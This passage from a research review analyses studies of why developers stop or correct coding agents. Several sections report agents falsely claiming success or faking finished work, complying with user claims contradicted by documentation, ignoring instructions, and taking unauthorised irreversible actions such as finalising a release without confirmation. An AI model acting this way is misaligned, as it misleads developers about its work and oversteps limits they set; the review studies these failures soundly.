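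Other evidence suggests that deliberate shortcuts are less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and agent software on small repositories in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 runs, most never reported success after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The results are compatible, since an agent that rarely fakes finishing a small task can still be wrong about whether it has finished a large one.

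The same tests show a risk in correcting an agent. When the user insisted on a claim that the project's documentation contradicted, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with it in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Code never did. A developer who isn't sure of her diagnosis should probably ask the agent to check it before telling it to change the code.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of complaints about false reports grew, while the share about faulty code fell. The rise in false reports was not statistically significant within IDE or CLI sessions alone. Part of it may therefore come from the growing number of CLI sessions, where false reports make up 26.66% of complaints, compared with 20.36% in IDE sessions.

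### Who fixes the problem

Only 9.33% of the episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* show a resolution. The outcome of the rest is unknown, so some of those problems may have been resolved. Developers are more likely to report that something is broken than to write back that it now works.

| How the problem was resolved | Share of visible resolutions | Approximate episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
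| The agent fixed it after pushback | 91.49% | 1,376 |
| The developer took over | 5.52% | 83 |
| The agent fixed it by itself | 2.99% | 45 |

Agents may correct themselves more often than the recorded episodes show. If an agent breaks a test and repairs it before the developer notices, the developer doesn't complain, so no episode is recorded. Self-correction was most common for malformed commands and similar errors, at 20.21% of visible resolutions, probably because the shell shows such errors immediately.

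The takeover rate is surely too low, because the judge counted a takeover only when the developer mentioned it in a prompt. The rate was highest after scope creep, at 13.33%. This must be a share of visible resolutions, since 13.33% of all scope creep episodes would be about 219, far more than the 83 takeovers in the whole study. The researchers suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing in a prompt what the agent should remove. Takeovers were also more common in IDE sessions (7.31%) than in CLI sessions (3.02%), which fits this explanation because editors often have such buttons. These rates are rough, because the judge was wrong about who fixed the problem in about 12% of a small test sample, which is higher than the overall takeover rate.

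Some takeovers that developers don't mention are visible in commits. Baumann and colleagues traced the code that agents wrote in sessions where at least some of it reached a commit. Of those lines, 59.4% survived into the commit, and the agent itself rewrote 8.1%, typically after pushback. Developers left out 29.8% and changed the remaining 3% or so by hand. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form.

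Taking over is harder when the agent doesn't explain where it stopped. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) modified repair tasks to include obstacles that only outside help could remove. The agents usually had enough evidence of the obstacle within a few steps, but they often kept trying or claimed success. When they handed the task over, they reliably named the obstacle but often left out how far they had got and what they had verified. A developer who takes over may then have to rerun the tests to find out what still needs doing.

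### Problems that return in the next session

Starting a new session clears a confused conversation, but it doesn't necessarily prevent another problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that the next session in the same repository had a problem with probability 0.519 if the previous session had one, and 0.336 if it didn't.

This difference could arise even if one bad session doesn't cause the next, because some repositories are harder to work on and some developers complain more. Suppose half of all sessions came from repositories where 62% of sessions have a problem, and the other half from repositories where 20% do. Even if each session within a repository were independent of the one before it, the two probabilities would be almost exactly 0.519 and 0.336. The real data probably contain both differences between repositories and problems that carry over from one session to the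 next.

Among pairs of adjacent sessions that both had problems, malformed commands and similar errors were 4.1 times as likely to appear in the second session if they had appeared in the first, compared with 1.6 times for faulty code. A wrong path or an unusual shell would cause the same error in every new session until someone fixed it or described it in the project's instructions. A developer who restarts twice over the same error should look for a cause outside the conversation.

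### Why abandoned sessions are missing

SWE-chat misses sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent did, because its logging tool links each log to a commit. If such sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the mean success score of 73.2 that Baumann and colleagues report would fall to

0.8 × 73.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 58.6

The 20% is a share of all sessions, recorded and missing, so with almost 18,000 recorded, there would be about 4,500 missing. If the missing sessions equalled only 20% of the recorded number, or about 3,600, the mean would fall less, to 61.0.

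The same correction would lower the share of code that survives from 59.4% to about 47.5%, if the abandoned sessions produced as much code on average as the others. Nobody knows whether the true share of abandoned sessions is 5% or 30%.

### Rejected and abandoned pull requests

GitHub keeps a record when someone closes a pull request without merging it, so some abandoned work is visible. But *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear explanation from a reviewer in 67.9% of the rejected agent pull requests it sampled.

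When researchers can tell why a pull request was rejected, the reason is often something other than the agent's code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found visible signs of agent failure, such as failed tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% closed for other reasons, such as duplicate work or inactivity. The reason for the remaining 33.1% was unknown, so agent failures could account for anywhere from about 36% to 69% of the rejections. Visible failures appeared in 47.8% of Codex's rejected pull requests and 24.2% of Devin's.

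*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests. Of these, 38% had received no meaningful review. Another 31% had problems with the pull request as a whole, such as being replaced by a newer one, and only 22% had problems with the code. Thirty-eight of the pull requests were no longer accessible.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists 14 reasons why agents' bug fixes were rejected. According to the summary of its results in *VeeReview* (2026), 46.41% of the fixes were not merged, and inactivity was the most common reason in a sample of 306 (17.3%). Failures in automated checks accounted for 6.9%. In 23 cases (about 7.5%), the agent had become unreachable, hit a usage limit or otherwise failed to deliver. These include runs that developers never decided to stop.

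These percentages can't simply be averaged because the studies define their categories differently. At least two of the studies also use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so their results are not fully independent.

The person who closes a pull request may also be someone other than the developer who ran the agent. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that open-source maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Maintainers closed most of them without a comment or review. Some of the stated reasons concerned the code, such as a failed build, but others concerned the project's AI policy, the contributor's profile or the impression that AI had written the code. The developer may have been happy with the agent's work, so such a closure is weak evidence of why she would stop a run.

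Agents sometimes abandon the work too. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found this in 3.8% of rejected pull requests that had received human feedback. This looks rare next to the 38% that nobody reviewed, although the figures come from different samples.

A pull request doesn't show what the agent did before someone closed it. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) is a dataset of 363,624 tasks given to agents on GitHub's servers, nearly all of them to Copilot's cloud agent. It includes full logs and links them to pull requests, whether or not they were merged. Developers didn't have to install a logging tool or commit anything, so the dataset avoids the main reason SWE-chat misses failures. It leaves out private repositories and agents that run on a developer's own machine.

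Richards and colleagues don't report how many tasks developers abandoned. The dataset has about 46,000 fewer pull requests than tasks, but this gap doesn't measure abandonment, because some tasks may share a pull request or not need one, and GitHub no longer returns some pull requests. Estimating an abandonment rate would require following each task to its end and checking whether the developer used any of the result.

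## What the reasons show about agent judgment

Some reasons for stopping a coding agent reveal little about its judgment. A faulty loop is a programming error, and a developer who interrupts because she already has the help she needs may have found no fault with the agent. Most of the other reasons concern five decisions an agent has to make during a run.

| Judgment | Evidence that agents fall short | Strength of the evidence |
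| --- | --- | --- |
| When to ask | Complaints about wrong guesses that a question could have prevented | Moderate: agents do guess wrongly, but nobody has measured how many extra questions it would take to prevent this |
| How far a request extends | Complaints about unrequested changes, including edits made in reply to a question | Moderate for unrequested actions, weak for unneeded code, since human developers add about as much |
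| Which instructions still bind | The largest group of complaints, and experiments in which compliance falls as the work goes on | Strong, though the cause is mostly unknown |
| What cannot be undone | A few well-documented losses, and experiments with unauthorised actions | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
| How much effort a task deserves | Edits made before the agent has looked closely enough, success reported without a check, loops and slow runs | Moderate for too little checking, weak for too much work |

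The evidence is strongest for failures to follow instructions because an analyst can often find both the rule and the action that broke it in the conversation. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, direct evidence in the log supported 94.18% of the cases in which the LLM judge blamed a failure to follow a clear instruction. These cases come from user complaints, usually made after a turn has ended. McMillan's experiment with a simple commenting rule supports the same conclusion without relying on complaints.

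Better compliance would also have prevented some of the irreversible damage, even if the agent didn't recognise that its action was irreversible. In most of the 11 episodes with hard-to-reverse damage, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. For example, one agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another downgraded core packages in an environment for training models.

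Agents can misjudge how much work a task needs and do too little or too much. Developers can more easily show that an agent did too little, because they can point to a file it never opened or a feature it never tried. To show that it did too much, they have to show that a file it read was unnecessary, and the agent may have needed to read the file to find that out.

### How often agents ask

Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than developers interrupt it. The researchers sorted 500,000 interactive sessions by the complexity of the developer's goal. Questions and interruptions both became more common as goals became more complex, but questions increased faster. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

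In SWE-chat, by contrast, Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. It asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the committed code it wrote, while developers interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The researchers were surprised that it asked so much less often than Anthropic had reported.

The two teams probably counted different things. Anthropic grouped Claude's own stops by reason in the same way as developers' interruptions.

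| Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of these stops are clarification in the narrow sense. In its post, Anthropic compares interruptions with stops it calls "clarification questions" but doesn't say whether these include all five groups.

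SWE-chat's rate seems to be based on calls to AskUserQuestion, a Claude Code tool that shows the developer a question and a set of possible answers. Baumann and colleagues use such a call as their example of clarification. If they counted only these calls, they missed questions asked in ordinary text, such as the billing agent's question about the time zone.

The dataset's totals fit this explanation. Claude Code accounts for about 158,000 turns by the same rough estimate as before, and the 3.1% with a question come to about 4,900. The dataset contains 8,601 calls to AskUserQuestion, or just under two per turn with a question, which is plausible for an agent that sometimes asks two things at once.

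Plans could also account for some of the gap. An agent that submits a plan is asking for approval, and Anthropic warns that plan mode may have affected its figures. SWE-chat contains 2,966 plan submissions, equal to about 1.9% of the estimated Claude Code turns. Adding them to the questions would raise the rate of agent-initiated stops to about 5%, slightly above the 4.5% interruption rate. Excluding plan refusals from the interruptions would widen the difference. The 5% is an upper estimate because one turn can contain both a question and a plan, but a modest change in definition can reverse whether agent-initiated stops or interruptions are more common.

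The samples differ too. SWE-chat covers only developers who publish their logs, and most of its sessions are later than Anthropic's. Auto mode nudges Claude to continue without asking, which would lower the rate of questions in later sessions. SWE-chat's turns are also shorter, which may mean its tasks are simpler, and Anthropic found that Claude asks fewer questions on simple tasks.

A different denominator is a less likely explanation. Even if Anthropic compared the shares of sessions with at least one stop, interruptions should still be more common than questions at SWE-chat's rates. If stops were spread at random, a 13-turn session would have about a 33% chance of including a question and a 45% chance of including an interruption. The order would reverse only if questions were spread much more evenly across sessions than interruptions.

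Labeling SWE-chat's turns by Anthropic's method would be the most direct way to settle this. Until someone does, the 3% is better read as how often Claude uses one tool than as how often it asks anything.

Neither rate measures whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong time. An agent could ask twice as often and still build infinite scroll for a developer who wanted page links, if it never asked about pagination.

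The right number of questions also depends on the developer, so asking the same question can be good judgment in one session and bad judgment in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong guess leads to 15 minutes of rework and answering a question takes her one minute. Asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 7%. If she has left her desk and won't see the question for half an hour, the agent may do better to guess, provided she can easily undo the result.

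### Where developers want agents to check in

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The researchers also compared these preferences with the reasons developers gave for intervening. Developers mostly intervene mid-run.

| Reason for intervening | Check-in wanted | Developers who gave this reason | Other developers |
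| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
| It changed more than requested | When it departs from the original plan | 59% | 34% |
| It used too much time or budget | When time or token use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Developers therefore seem to want to be asked questions at the points where agents have gone wrong for them before. The researchers tested 70 combinations of a reason and a check-in, and 14 showed a clear association. Some of these associations may exist only because people who tick many boxes on one question also tick many on another, but in most of the 14 pairs the reason and the check-in concerned related problems.

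None of the 14 involved risky commands or repeated unsuccessful actions. Developers who had stopped a dangerous command were not clearly more likely to want any particular check-in than those who hadn't. This could be because most developers want protection for critical code whether or not they have stopped such a command.

Developers may want check-ins but not use them well. Most of the same developers often approve some kinds of action without close review, so another yes-or-no prompt before a risky command may also get a quick yes. A question such as "page links or infinite scroll?" is harder to answer without thinking, because the answer changes what the agent builds. Asking developers to clarify their request may therefore help more than asking for permission more often.

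### Trends in complaints and interventions

The complaints in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. In the researchers' linear fit, the number of episodes per developer message fell by 0.000264 per day, or roughly 0.12 over about 450 days. That is almost as much as the average rate in IDE sessions (0.132).

Part of this fall probably comes from the growing number of CLI sessions, which have an average rate of only 0.051. If developers had switched entirely from IDE to CLI agents while both rates stayed constant, the overall rate would have fallen by about 0.08, or two-thirds of the estimated change. The actual switch was only partial, so agents probably improved, but by less than the fall in the overall rate.

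The mix of complaints also changed. The shares of wrong diagnoses, scope creep and faulty code fell, while the shares of broken instructions and false reports grew. Of these two, only the share of broken instructions clearly grew within both IDE and CLI sessions.

Complaints about broken instructions can make up a growing share of all complaints even if agents aren't breaking more instructions. For example, if complaints fell from 12 to 6 per 100 messages while the share about broken instructions rose from 30% to 45%, complaints about broken instructions would fall from 3.6 to 2.7 per 100 messages. The published trends don't show whether the actual rate of these complaints rose or fell.

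The researchers suggest that training rewards correct code and finished tasks more than it rewards following a developer's rules or reporting honestly. Tests can check code automatically, but someone has to read the conversation to see whether the agent respected a request not to touch the to-do list. This explanation is plausible, but developers may also have started giving agents more rules, and so more chances to break one.

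The researchers also note that broken instructions and faulty code occur in the same session less often than chance would predict (0.71 times the expected rate). They take this as a sign that following rules and writing correct code are separate abilities. Part of the pattern could come from combining CLI sessions, which have a larger share of broken instructions, with IDE sessions, which have a larger share of faulty code.

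Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Claude classified the tasks by difficulty and judged whether they succeeded, so the success rate depends on Claude's assessment of Claude Code's work.

The agent succeeded more often while staff intervened less per session. This is encouraging, because success should not have risen if staff were only letting more mistakes pass. But staff may have become better at writing requests and choosing tasks, and shorter sessions would reduce interventions per session even if the rate per turn stayed the same. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions, so the hardest tasks may not have needed less help.

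Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It bases this partly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, 99.9% of Claude Code turns last less than about 42 minutes. Baumann and colleagues similarly compare a later METR estimate of 12 hours with a 55-minute turn in SWE-chat.

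Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, and an agent might finish the same task in 40 minutes. A developer who could lose a database may also reasonably want better than a 50% chance of success. METR's tasks also don't involve a user who clarifies the request along the way, and agents seem to do much worse on tasks that do.

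### When requirements arrive gradually

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) tested agents on two versions of 75 difficult programming tasks from existing benchmarks. In one version, the agent received the complete specification at the start. In the other, a language model played the developer, opening with a brief, vague request and revealing the requirements over several messages. The final code was judged by the same tests and grading criteria in both versions.

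The researchers based this simulated developer on SWE-chat's "expert nitpickers". It wrote short, direct messages. It could search the project and read the agent's changes, but it could not edit files or run tests. It replied only when the agent sent it a message, so the experiment is closer to pushback than to mid-run interruption.

| Model | Solved with the full specification | Solved with gradual requirements |
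| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The strongest models lost about half their success rate, and each attempt cost two to four times as much. The last column averages two runs, each with a different model as the developer, while the researchers ran the full-specification tasks only once. The drop for the two strongest models is still too large to be mainly noise.

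Little of the models' difficulty came from not knowing what the developer wanted. In some cases, a strong model's first plan covered more than 80% of the detailed goals. By the end, GPT-5.5 and both Claude models had addressed over 90% of them on average, according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored all the models' work, including its own. They still failed most of the tasks, because code that addresses every goal can still implement one incorrectly.

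GPT-5.5 also sorted the causes of 287 failed attempts, with more than one label allowed for each. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations and bad assumptions made up about 14%. The bugs reflect programming skill more than judgment. The forgotten requirements were ones the developer had stated earlier and the agent never implemented, which adds to the evidence that agents have trouble keeping track of which instructions still apply.

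About another 12% of the labels marked requirements that the simulated developer had never mentioned, which wasn't the agent's fault. These omissions don't explain the whole drop. Even if they had caused one in five of Opus 4.8's failures, correcting all of those failures would raise its success rate to about 41%, well below 50.7%.

The gradual pace may not have caused most of the loss. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a more cooperative simulated user, who gave the requirements in fewer messages. When the same model played both users, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 29.3% with the cooperative user, compared with 22.7% and 25.3% with the nitpicker. Most of the loss therefore occurred even with the cooperative user. Receiving a task through conversation seems to be harder than receiving it as a document, and spreading it over more messages may make it somewhat harder still.

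The same agent can look twice as capable on the same task when the developer writes everything down first, which affects what we can infer from stops in real runs.

### Avoiding actions that users rejected

If developers' objections are sensible, an agent that avoids the actions they objected to should do better. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It replayed 89 recorded sessions in which a user had pushed back at least once, each from the start with a new agent and a simulated user.

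Kim and colleagues had language models extract from each recording what the user wanted, what she would accept, and what led her to make each request. The simulated user checked each turn against this description and objected only when the new agent gave it a reason to. Resending the original messages wouldn't work, because a complaint about an early commit makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

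The researchers then told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. Both were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The score for each replay combined the share of the user's goals that the agent met with the number of messages the simulated user had to send:

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

The message counts exclude the opening request. The agent that avoided the actions won in 52 sessions, lost in 23 and tied in 14. Counting a tie as half a win gives the reported win rate of 66.3%.

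An agent can win under this score by needing fewer user messages, even if its work is no better. Suppose the real user sent four messages after her opening request, and both agents meet 80% of the goals. If one agent needs three messages from the simulated user and the other needs five, they score 1.0 and 0.67. The 66.3% therefore shows that avoiding the actions led to a better combination of results and user effort, but not that it led to better code.

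The comparison also favors the agent that avoids the actions, because the other agent was told to repeat known mistakes, unlike an ordinary agent. Both agents received their instructions after someone had identified the objections, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could have anticipated them.

The result depends heavily on the simulated user. With three other designs, the win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, never clearly different from chance. Kim and colleagues used the test to compare simulators, and treated a higher win rate as a sign of more realistic responses. This is reasonable if the recorded objections were justified, but it means the 66.3% win rate isn't independent proof that they were.

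### What a stop cannot show

The number of stops depends on the agent, but also on how well the developer spots problems and how often she stops a run that is going well:

interruption rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Here *b* is the share of turns that are going wrong, *d* is the chance that the developer interrupts one of those turns, and *f* is the chance that she interrupts a turn that is going fine. The table uses invented numbers.

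| Developer | Turns going wrong | Of these, interrupted | Sound turns interrupted | Interruption rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive, with a good agent | 10% | 63% | 3% | 9% |
| Less attentive, with a worse agent | 30% | 23% | 3% | 9% |
| Hardly watching, with the same worse agent | 30% | 5% | 1% | 2.2% |

The first two developers have the same interruption rate, although one's agent goes wrong three times as often as the other's. The third developer has by far the lowest rate and probably the most undetected mistakes. An analyst who saw only the last column couldn't tell which agent has better judgment.

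Developers vary a lot in how they supervise agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from testing to security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest was specific to particular combinations of developer and activity or was measurement error. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review the agents' actions less closely, which would reduce both interruptions and complaints.

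Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that Claude does more work per instruction when the user knows more about the subject. Experts may therefore interrupt the agent less often per hour because they give clearer instructions, or more often per turn because each turn is longer and they notice more.

The way a developer writes requests can change which agent looks best, so two developers could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. Kim and colleagues had five models replay 58 sessions. GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the opening request was detailed and third when it was brief, and the reverse was true of Claude Opus 5.5. The exact ranks are uncertain because the groups had only 26 and 32 sessions and each model attempted each session once.

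The developer may also be wrong. If she tells the agent to clear a cache when the fault is in the code, and the agent obeys, the log shows only that she corrected it and it complied. A label such as "resolved after pushback" shows that she was satisfied at that point, but doesn't show whether her diagnosis was right.

A low number of stops is also weak evidence of good judgment, because developers may miss an agent's mistakes. Half of the surveyed developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 20% said they log or audit what agents do, so a harmful command that leaves no trace in the code could go unnoticed for a long time.

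None of the session-log studies discussed so far checks whether an interrupted run would have succeeded. They record what the developer stopped and sometimes what she wrote next, but they don't let the agent continue. SWE-WhatIf comes closest, but it replays whole sessions under changed instructions instead of resuming a run from the moment of interruption.

The PAUSE experiments suggest that resuming an interrupted run a few times could show whether it had been heading for failure. When Patel and colleagues resumed failed runs from a point shortly before the first edit, without giving any advice, only 4% succeeded. About 6% of runs that had originally succeeded failed when resumed. In that setting, a resumed run usually had the same result as before.

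Researchers could try this with SWE-chat by restoring the project and the conversation to the last tool call before an interruption and letting the same model continue several times. They would need the developer, or tests that reflect what she wanted, to judge the results, because the code she committed may be only one of several acceptable solutions. They would also have to resume comparable runs that nobody interrupted. Without them, a 60% failure rate among interrupted runs could mean that developers are good at recognizing runs that will fail, or that 60% of all runs on such tasks fail.
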